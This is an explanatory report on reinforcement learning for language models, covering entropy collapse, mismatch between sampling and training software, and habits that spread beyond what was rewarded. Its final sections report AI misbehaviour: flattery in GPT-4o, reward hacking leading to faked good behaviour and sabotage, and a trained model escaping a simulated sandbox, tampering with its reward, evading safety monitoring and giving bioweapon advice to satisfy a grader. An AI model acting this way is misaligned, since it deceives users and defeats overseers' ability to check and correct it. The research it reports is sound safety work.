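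A real GRPO step moves all the logits at once, which shifts the threshold somewhat. Wang, Xie and colleagues show that with fresh samples, these effects cancel out on average if the advantages are unrelated to the tokens' probabilities. The entropy therefore shrinks because likely tokens tend to get better rewards, not because of sampling alone.

The rule also explains why raising the upper limit works in DAPO. Clipping mostly affects rare tokens. The upper limit blocks updates that would raise entropy by making rare tokens more common, so a higher limit allows more of these updates. The lower limit blocks updates that would reduce entropy by making rare tokens even rarer. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same effects and concludes that suitable limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

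### Whether low entropy means poor performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula to the relation between entropy and performance, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

R = −a · e^H + b

where R is performance, H the policy's entropy, and a and b constants. With illustrative values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, accuracy is 35% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 50% at 0.3 and 60% at zero. On this view, a run pays for accuracy with entropy, and its ceiling is b − a, which it reaches when the entropy has run out. A trainer could estimate that ceiling early in a run. The formula also suggests that a run whose entropy is almost gone has little left to gain.

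Later results show that the relation does not hold across training methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 77.2% for DAPO, the best method on that test. Low entropy also sometimes accompanied useful sharpening in Verma's runs, and Verma advises reading entropy together with validation scores.

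Token entropy can also mislead, because a model's wording can stay varied while its range of problem-solving strategies shrinks. In an example from *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), token entropy went up from 6.85 to 7.27, but the entropy of the model's strategies dropped from 2.77 to 2.14.

### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy is to add a multiple of the entropy to the objective. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they used this bonus instead of the KL penalty. The right coefficient also changes during training. An adaptive version, one of the methods compared in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adjusts the coefficient to keep the entropy above a chosen floor, such as the model's entropy before training.

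Keeping entropy above a floor prevents one kind of failure but doesn't guarantee progress. In one of Verma's runs, entropy stayed high without selective clipping, but accuracy fluctuated. High entropy can also be a sign of a problem. The DAPO paper found that averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses gave each token of a long response less weight. Training then penalised long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly, and both entropy and response length rose unhealthily.

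Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, describe runs that swing between entropy collapse and entropy explosion. They attribute this to subtracting the group's average reward, and subtract a quantile instead. The 40% quantile, for example, is the lowest reward that at least 40% of the group's answers do not exceed. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and two answers out of ten are right, this quantile is 0, so the right answers gain probability and the wrong ones have no effect. If eight are right, the quantile is 1, and only the two wrong answers affect the update.

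### Selective clipping

Other methods act only on the tokens that change entropy most. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which removes the gradients of a small share of the tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to such tokens. Wang, Xie and colleagues use their own formula to find tokens with extreme effects on entropy, and remove the gradients of these tokens in responses with negative advantages. This kept entropy from falling as low as it did under GRPO.

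| Model and test | GRPO | With selective clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024, average accuracy | 16.9% | 19.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024, at least one of 32 attempts right | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, 500 held-out problems, average accuracy | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, 500 held-out problems, average accuracy | 53.0% | 60.4% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain in the second row is two problems. The results on the 500 held-out problems are more reliable, and they show a much larger benefit for the bigger model. The method can go wrong if the trainer removes too many tokens. When the researchers removed all the entropy-reducing tokens in good responses, entropy rose out of control.

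Verma recommends Clip-Cov but warns that it slows some collapses without preventing them. In one of Verma's runs, it produced an early gain on the evaluation, but the responses later became too short. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a worse failure in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov. The model solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. The responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then almost every answer in a group was wrong, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov, which works by removing gradients, had few left to remove.

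## Differences between the sampling and training software

Most labs sample from the model with one program and train it with another, and the two do slightly different arithmetic. The resulting training-inference mismatch exists before any update, so clipping cannot limit it. It can ruin a training run even when the reward is sound and every sample comes from the current weights.

### Why labs use two programs

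Generating a response and training on it are different computing tasks. A model generates one token at a time, so fast generation depends on handling many responses together and storing intermediate results for the text so far. During training the whole response already exists, so the software can process all its tokens at once, but it must also calculate gradients. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang are designed for generation, and FSDP and Megatron for training. After an update, the system copies the new weights to the sampling program. Labs often also quantise the sampler, storing its numbers with fewer bits, which speeds up generation but widens the mismatch between the sampling and training programs.

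### How identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but not 2.5. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The order depends on the kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor. Two kernels for the same formula may split up a sum differently, and a single kernel may split it differently when the number of responses in the batch changes.

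The resulting differences are mostly tiny, with a few large exceptions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines a sentence generated by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that begins "The problem states that". The two programs gave nearly the same probabilities to most of its tokens. At "that", however, the training software gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break instead. In a run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the difference for some tokens was close to 1, meaning that one program gave them almost 2.7 times the probability the other did.

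Mixture-of-experts models can magnify rounding errors. In each layer, a router sends each token to the few subnetworks, or experts, with the highest scores for it. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system, notes that these changes can happen independently at every layer and for every token. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch between 16-bit training and 8-bit sampling got worse as mixture-of-experts models got larger.

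### Training that only looks on-policy

On-policy training means learning from the current policy's own samples. If the sampling and training software compute different token probabilities, the samples come from a slightly different policy, even when the run takes only one step per batch before drawing new samples.

Suppose the training software gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the sampling software gives A 0.52, and both answers earn a reward of 1. The correct average update is zero because the rewards are equal. But without a baseline, and with a learning rate of 1, the average update raises A's logit by 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, only because the sampling software chooses A too often. Copying the new weights to the sampling software doesn't remove this bias, so the next batch raises A's probability again on average. If the difference between the two programs' logits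 stays constant, A's probability reaches about 0.92 after 100 updates.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. They split the expected update for a token into two terms:

E[R · s] = E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

where R is the reward, s is the gradient of the token's log-probability in the training software, and the averages are over the sampler's choices. The covariance term reflects which tokens led to reward. The first term is the drift, which disappears when the two programs agree. It acts like imitation training with the sampler as the teacher. Imitating a fixed teacher is harmless because training settles on a match. Here the teacher is a biased copy of the student and moves with it, so the error compounds. This would explain why models can learn by imitation from a completely different model, while small rounding differences can ruin an RL run.

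Subtracting the group's average reward would stop the drift in the two-answer example, since every advantage would be zero. In longer responses, it only reduces the drift. After a promising opening, the expected advantage is positive, so the update pulls the policy towards the sampler on the tokens that follow, including those that don't affect the answer.

### Why rare tokens and long episodes suffer most

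A rounding error that raises a token's logit by 0.1 makes the token 10% more probable if its probability was 0.01, but only 0.1% more probable if it was 0.99. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, where the ratios between the sampling and training programs' probabilities varied most for rare tokens.

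Longer responses give the programs more chances to disagree, and earlier disagreements change the text that later tokens follow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that, for pass-or-fail rewards and a bounded mismatch per token, the gradient error is at most a constant times T², where T is the number of tokens. If responses grow from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, this limit rises ninefold, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

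*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for agents. An agent's action changes what it observes next and which actions it can then take. For example, a different word in a search query can bring back different pages. A choice that works well when the sampler finishes the episode may therefore work badly when the trained policy finishes it.

### Sudden collapses in tool use

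In September 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance drew attention to the problem by reporting four failed GRPO runs. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools over several turns, using 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts per step. The model learned steadily at first, but then the gradients suddenly exploded and it collapsed. The usual fixes did not help. Runs with one update per batch failed, as did those with four, so the researchers suspected the software rather than the algorithm.

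That argument infers the mismatch is the cause by ruling out other causes, but the runs did not isolate its effect. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* instead attributes collapse to updates that lower the probability of right answers along with wrong ones, and reports that PPO has been comparatively stable on agent search tasks. Mismatch alone does not readily explain that difference, since PPO runs also use separate sampling and training programs.

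### Replacing BF16 with FP16

A month later, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced the mismatch to the number format. BF16 (bfloat16) and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses 8 of them for range and 7 for precision, while FP16 uses 5 for range and 10 for precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16. Because FP16's steps are eight times finer, the two programs are much more likely to round to the same result. The researchers measured a mismatch over whole responses that was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

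The researchers tested the change on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Each batch had 64 questions with eight responses each, and the model took four gradient steps per batch. They ran the main comparisons in two training libraries, VeRL and Oat.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
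|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masking of whole responses | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the FP16 run scored 39% and the masked BF16 run 34%. FP16 also helped a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Training in BF16 with a 32-bit sampler was also stable, but the sampler generated text at about a third of the speed.

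FP16 is almost as fast as BF16, but the largest number it can represent is about 66,000, compared with about 3 × 10^38 for BF16. Small gradients can also round to zero, so the software has to multiply the loss by a large factor, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. Qi and colleagues expect that very large models may need extra engineering to keep numbers within range.

FP16 was not sufficient when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which collapsed much as it had in BF16. The two studies' results are compatible if FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it, because a smaller error can still accumulate.

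### Training with the mismatch removed

The strongest evidence that small disagreements can cause collapse came in May 2026 from the zero-mismatch study, which used a sampling program called VeXact. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training software and fixes the order of every sum, so its log-probabilities match the training software's to the last bit. The researchers could therefore sample with vLLM to introduce the mismatch or with VeXact to remove it, without changing the model, data or algorithm.

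| Run | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts, training reward | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
| Same run, AIME 2024 score | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | Reached 0.534 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO, recalculated probabilities | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650 and almost to zero after step 1,665 | Stayed near 0.93 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO, sampler's probabilities | Fell to about 0.4 | Stayed near 0.93 |

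The first two rows come from a plain policy gradient with one update per batch, so neither reused samples nor clipping can explain the collapse. The last two rows give training rewards and compare two ways of obtaining the old policy's probabilities for the importance ratio. The training software can recalculate them, but then the ratio doesn't account for the policy that generated the text. Taking them from the sampler corrects the ratio's denominator, but the update still adjusts probabilities as the training software calculates them. In a separate check on early updates, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

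The GRPO result held across three random seeds and for a small Llama model. However, all the tasks were mathematical, and the comparison does not show that mismatch caused the ByteDance collapses or any other particular failure.

### Why the mismatch grows during a run

In many failing runs the mismatch grows, although one would expect it to stay about the same if rounding were the only cause. Researchers have explained this growth in different ways.

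Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the growing mismatch as an optimisation problem. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch rose. The gradients had been growing, when they would be expected to shrink as the model learned its training problems, so the researchers inferred that the gradients were increasingly dominated by noise. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its value suppressed the mismatch. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where the model's output is unusually sensitive to rounding.

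Dong and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Mismatch gives some tokens too much weight and others too little. If these errors are related to the advantages, the model in effect maximises the intended objective plus an unintended term, which training can keep increasing. They call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. In their 30-billion-parameter model, correcting the token weights slowed the growth of the mismatch, while tighter token clipping, which also alters the weights, accelerated it.

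They then deliberately changed the token weights in a GSPO run where the mismatch had not grown abnormally. A 20% increase in the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1 started abnormal growth, but random changes that averaged out to zero did not. This suggests that systematic bias, rather than random noise, caused the growth, at least in that model. A larger mismatch also distorts the weights further, which increases the mismatch again. This feedback may be why returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent collapse.

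Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the usual methods improve the wrong policy. Users receive answers from the sampling software, but the update improves the model as the training software runs it. Let J be the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ the policy in the training software before and after an update, and μ₁ and μ₂ the same two versions in the sampling software. Then

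J(μ₂) − J(μ₁) = [J(μ₂) − J(π₂)] + [J(π₂) − J(π₁)] + [J(π₁) − J(μ₁)]

Suppose an update raises accuracy in the training software from 60% to 62%, while accuracy in the sampling software falls from 59% to 58%. The three terms are −4, +2 and +1 points, which sum to −1. The training objective improves, but the model that people use gets worse.

These accounts overlap a good deal. Mismatch is part of a feedback loop in all of them, and drift is a systematic bias of the kind Dong and colleagues describe. The success of a lower learning rate does not show which account is right, because smaller updates would also slow drift and any other accumulating bias.

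A mild bias may do no visible harm in a short run but accumulate enough to ruin a long one, which may also explain why labs disagree about how serious the problem is. Marek and Ryabinin cite one team that found 8-bit sampling stable with a simple correction, and a Microsoft team whose runs diverged with 16-bit sampling despite efforts to minimise the mismatch.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

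Repeating Zhang, Li and colleagues' run with VeXact would test whether noisy optimisation can cause the collapse without mismatch. Mismatch would be a symptom if the run still collapsed at around step 300, but a necessary part of the cause if training remained stable at the full learning rate.

The same approach could test the objective-level account by training a mixture-of-experts model with no mismatch, but with token clipping or deliberately distorted weights. The VeXact runs with GRPO used token clipping and stayed stable, so clipping alone was not enough to destabilise a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But Dong and colleagues' claim concerns mixture-of-experts models, and VeXact's only run with such a model had no clipping.

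One could test Liang and colleagues' account by generating answers from a collapsed checkpoint with both the training software and the sampler. If only the sampler's answers were bad, that would mean training had improved the policy as the training software computes it, but not the policy that is actually used to generate answers. If both sets were bad, the weights themselves would be damaged.

### Reweighting and discarding samples

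The most common correction weights each token by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the sampler, with a cap on this importance weight. The cap leaves some of the bias uncorrected. In common GRPO implementations, the correction needs an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the training computation.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token's weight, even uncapped, corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how often the sampler produced the text before it. Li and Liu (2025) show that the remaining bias can grow with the square of the response length. Weighting the whole response removes the bias, but the variance can then grow exponentially with its length. In Li and Liu's formula, a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token multiplies the upper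 bound on the variance by about 2.7 over 1,000 tokens and by about 22,000 over 10,000.

Masking avoids extreme weights by discarding any response whose overall ratio is too large. Liu, Li and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a version based on the geometric mean of the token ratios. The discarded responses still take compute to generate but contribute nothing to training, and masking slowed learning in Qi and colleagues' test.

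Evidence on these corrections conflicts. In the VeXact study, both capping token weights and masking whole responses in the same run came closest to matching the run without mismatch. Without such a run for comparison, choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' runs, capping token weights prevented the collapse, while most other corrections only delayed it. Masking also failed to keep training stable in Liang and colleagues' tests with an 8-bit sampler.

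### Subtracting the drift

Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, calculates the drift at each token and subtracts it. In the two-answer example, it would subtract the spurious 0.02 and leave an average update of zero. The sampler has to record the log-probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at each position. Recording them added less than 1% to the running time. The table shows training accuracy on mathematics for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with increasingly coarse samplers. The cache is the sampler's store of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

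| Sampler | No correction | Capped token weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| With a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The researchers deliberately made the mismatch severe to simulate longer runs with a milder mismatch. The results support drift as a cause of collapse, but the advantage over capped weights appeared only with the coarsest sampler. In their smaller tests, clipping failed with quantised samplers but worked with stale samples.

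Score centering can still fail when the policy moves far from the sampler. Bai, Ye and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the sampling policy, rather than to the usual reference model. Combined with capped weights, this penalty did best on all six agent tasks they tested. It scored 14.3% higher than score centering on AppWorld, a tool-use test, and 9.9 times as high as the next-best method on the game BabyAI. Many of these runs also used samples from older policies, so the gains don't show how well the method handles rounding errors alone.

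### Replaying the choice of experts

Rollout routing replay removes one source of mismatch in mixture-of-experts models. As *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains, the sampler records which experts handled each token, and the training software sends the token to the same ones. If the sampler used experts 2 and 7, training uses 2 and 7 even if its own router would have chosen 2 and 5. The training software still calculates each expert's weight, so the router can keep learning.

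For each token, the sampler has to store one number for every expert chosen in each layer. For an episode of 32,000 tokens in a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token, *Miles v0.1*'s 32-bit format would take about 49 megabytes. Replay also does not address rounding inside the experts.

Replay can introduce its own bias, which *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses. The gradient applies to the recorded experts, but the updated model may choose others when it runs without replay. *PR2* (2026) warns that reusing the old policy's expert choices may keep gradients from reaching experts that the router would start to use after further updates.

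### Making the arithmetic match

The two programs can also agree more closely if both use the same low-precision number format. LMSYS trained and sampled in 8-bit precision and reports that this effectively eliminated the mismatch caused by quantisation and made training faster and more stable. The programs can still differ in their kernels and in the order in which they add numbers.

Bitwise-identical kernels, as in VeXact, remove those differences too. They take a lot of work to write and maintain, because every operation must give the same result whatever the batch size, and they give up some of the optimisations that make generation fast. They also don't correct for samples from older policies. A lab that cannot use them in every run can still do a short run with matched kernels to test whether mismatch is causing a failure and which correction works best.

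### Lowering the learning rate and rejecting updates

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no change to the sampling software. They keep the normal learning rate at first, then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the step number at which responses suddenly get longer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this happened near step 110. Halving the rate every 204 steps kept the run stable, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, responses lengthened near step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 is therefore based on two models from one family. The lower learning rate also means that later updates teach the model less, and decay that starts too late may not prevent collapse.

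Liang and colleagues instead test each update before keeping it. After copying the new weights to the sampler, they generate answers to validation problems and check whether the training software favours the good answers more than the sampler does. If the gap is too large, they restore the previous weights. They combined this test with capped importance weights, trained two Qwen3 models with an 8-bit sampler, and reported scores averaged over five mathematics tests.

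| Method | 4 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% | No |
| Masking | 63.4% | 51.7% | No |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% | No |
| Capped weights and update test | 66.7% | 54.0% | Yes |

In a comparison without the capped weights, a run in which the test rejected 53.5% of updates stayed stable, while a run that rejected 67.0% at random collapsed, so the benefit did not come merely from making fewer updates. But the test requires extra sampling after every update, and each rejected update wastes the computation spent on it. Without the capped weights, the test prevented collapse, but the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.8%, below ordinary GRPO's best result.

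## Behaviour that spreads beyond what was rewarded

A training run can change the model's behaviour on requests that earned no reward, even with matched software, fresh samples and a steady reward curve. Gradients do not explode and training scores do not fall, so the first sign may be a user's complaint. Most evidence of this spread comes from a few incidents that companies later explained and from experiments designed to cause it.

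### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. The click-based reward probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

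A modest change in weighting can reverse which answer a combined reward scores higher. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the click-based reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though neither scorer has got worse.

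OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem partly because one of them resembled the new reward. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, which is expected when a model is trained to please them. The offline tests also looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user results.

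OpenAI saw the problem clearly after monitoring the release for two days. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

### Goblins from one personality

The next case had a much narrower cause, a reward OpenAI used to train the style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward also favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. When staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the outputs containing them tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

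The Nerdy personality supplied 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, yet as creature words became more common with that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Such a rise is much harder to notice in other responses because the words are so rare there. If mentions tripled everywhere, a rate of 78 per 10,000 Nerdy responses would become 234, while a rate of 1 per 10,000 other responses would become only 3.

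OpenAI discovered the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. A larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted the investigation that traced the habit to the Nerdy reward.

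OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model launched without the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its imitation data contained many examples of both words. The investigators also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

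The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is good but indirect. OpenAI infers the spread from two rates that rose together and from a reward that favoured the words. An otherwise identical run without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test.

### Accidental training on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to this reasoning, a model could avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. A developer who relied on the reasoning would then overestimate how much the model's behaviour had improved.

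The mistake is easy to make in a complicated training system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's runs to train on written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning.

### Why a rewarded habit turns up elsewhere

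Shared weights can spread a habit from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose a vector x represents a prompt's features, and the logit for a creature word is w · x, with the same weights w for every prompt. Rewarding the word on prompt x adds some multiple of x to w, so the logit on another prompt x′ changes by the same multiple of x · x′.

If the two lists have the same length as vectors, the logit change on the second prompt equals the change on the first multiplied by the cosine similarity of the lists. Suppose training raises the logit by 1 with the Nerdy prompt, which makes a rare word 2.7 times as common. Without the prompt, the word becomes 2.5 times as common if the similarity is 0.9, and 1.6 times as common if it is 0.5. If the similarity is zero, the word's frequency doesn't change. A near-equal rise in both conditions, as in the goblin case, suggests that the model barely distinguished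 between them when producing the word.

A policy that wrote about goblins only for Nerdy users would have earned the same Nerdy reward as one that wrote about them for everyone, so that reward did not favour limiting the habit to Nerdy users. A trainer who wants that limit has to reward it, for instance by including ordinary prompts on which mentioning goblins lowers the reward.

Developers often train a new model to imitate an earlier model's responses, so a habit that RL made common in the earlier model enters the new model's training data before its own RL begins. The habit can then pass from one generation of models to the next, which OpenAI describes as a feedback loop.

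Filtering out the visible examples of a habit may not stop it from passing to later models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that versions of Google's Gemini had after imitation training alone and that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example responses removed both traits, but dropping the same prompts from the data did not. The traits came largely from the model that wrote the examples, through features of its text that the researchers could not identify. OpenAI's word filter is therefore a less certain fix than removing the reward, because the remaining responses still came from models that had the habit.

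### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Verbal tics are mostly harmless, but a model rewarded for cheating on a coding task may come to behave badly in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, leads to broad misconduct.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with real training tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it with RL on some of Anthropic's production coding environments (tasks with their tools and scorers). The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like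 tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Preventing the cheating remedied the wider misconduct, as did making the safety training more diverse. A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scorer was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct disappeared. The spread therefore seems to depend on what the act implies in its context. A model that breaks a rule may produce the same code as one that follows an unusual instruction, but learn something different about how to behave.

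*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partly reproduced the effect in Olmo-7B, an open model. The worst examples of misalignment came from runs that used a prompt, but some of the runs that used synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. Misalignment was more common where the model reasoned explicitly about the hack.

### Eighty hackable environments

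In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. For its second experiment, it then deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments that either a model had exploited in an earlier run or reviewers had found to be exploitable.

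Anthropic then put the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the real incidents, with another language model simulating the results of every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

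The comparison models included the same model before this training and several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version of the model shows that the extra training caused the change. It is more informative than the comparison with the public models, which differ in many other ways. Training another model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the effect of the cheating from the effect of more RL on agent tasks.

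The experiment also had a far higher share of exploitable environments than normal training. Every environment in it was exploitable, whereas Anthropic's review of its production mix that spring flagged just over one in ten for problems of any kind. The company credits its filtering with keeping its released models from behaving this badly and suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the real incidents. The experiment makes both claims plausible but does not test them. Anthropic also found evidence that adding environments designed to train good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking.

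### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct can spread from a narrow source, as bad conduct can. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated conversations in twelve domains to put each trait under pressure. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants brighter lights on 620 robots before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. A good answer suggests a workaround or limits the update to a few idle machines.

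These conversations made up 5% of the RL data. Training the baseline model used the same amount of computation, but only standard data. In a narrower version, the conversations in the 5% were all about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects.

| Conversations used | Separate tests | Improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
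| All domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19, none on health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

Training on the health conversations even reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. To see whether the conversations or the reward mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The reward for the traits proved necessary, since the model rewarded for helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

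The trained behaviour was also harder to undo. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser. In a separate test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, and the previously trained model's scores on tests outside medicine fell much less than the baseline's. That baseline was a model from before RL, so the resistance could come from extensive RL of any kind.

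Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with 100 steps of GRPO on their own data. They found much weaker effects in two other models, and suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach those models much and that newer models had less room to improve. Beneficial behaviour has therefore spread beyond what was rewarded in at least two models from one company, but developers cannot count on this in other models.

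### Models that follow the grader

A model that scores well may have learned to work out what its grader rewards rather than to do good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this disposition reward-seeking. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4, in line with a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

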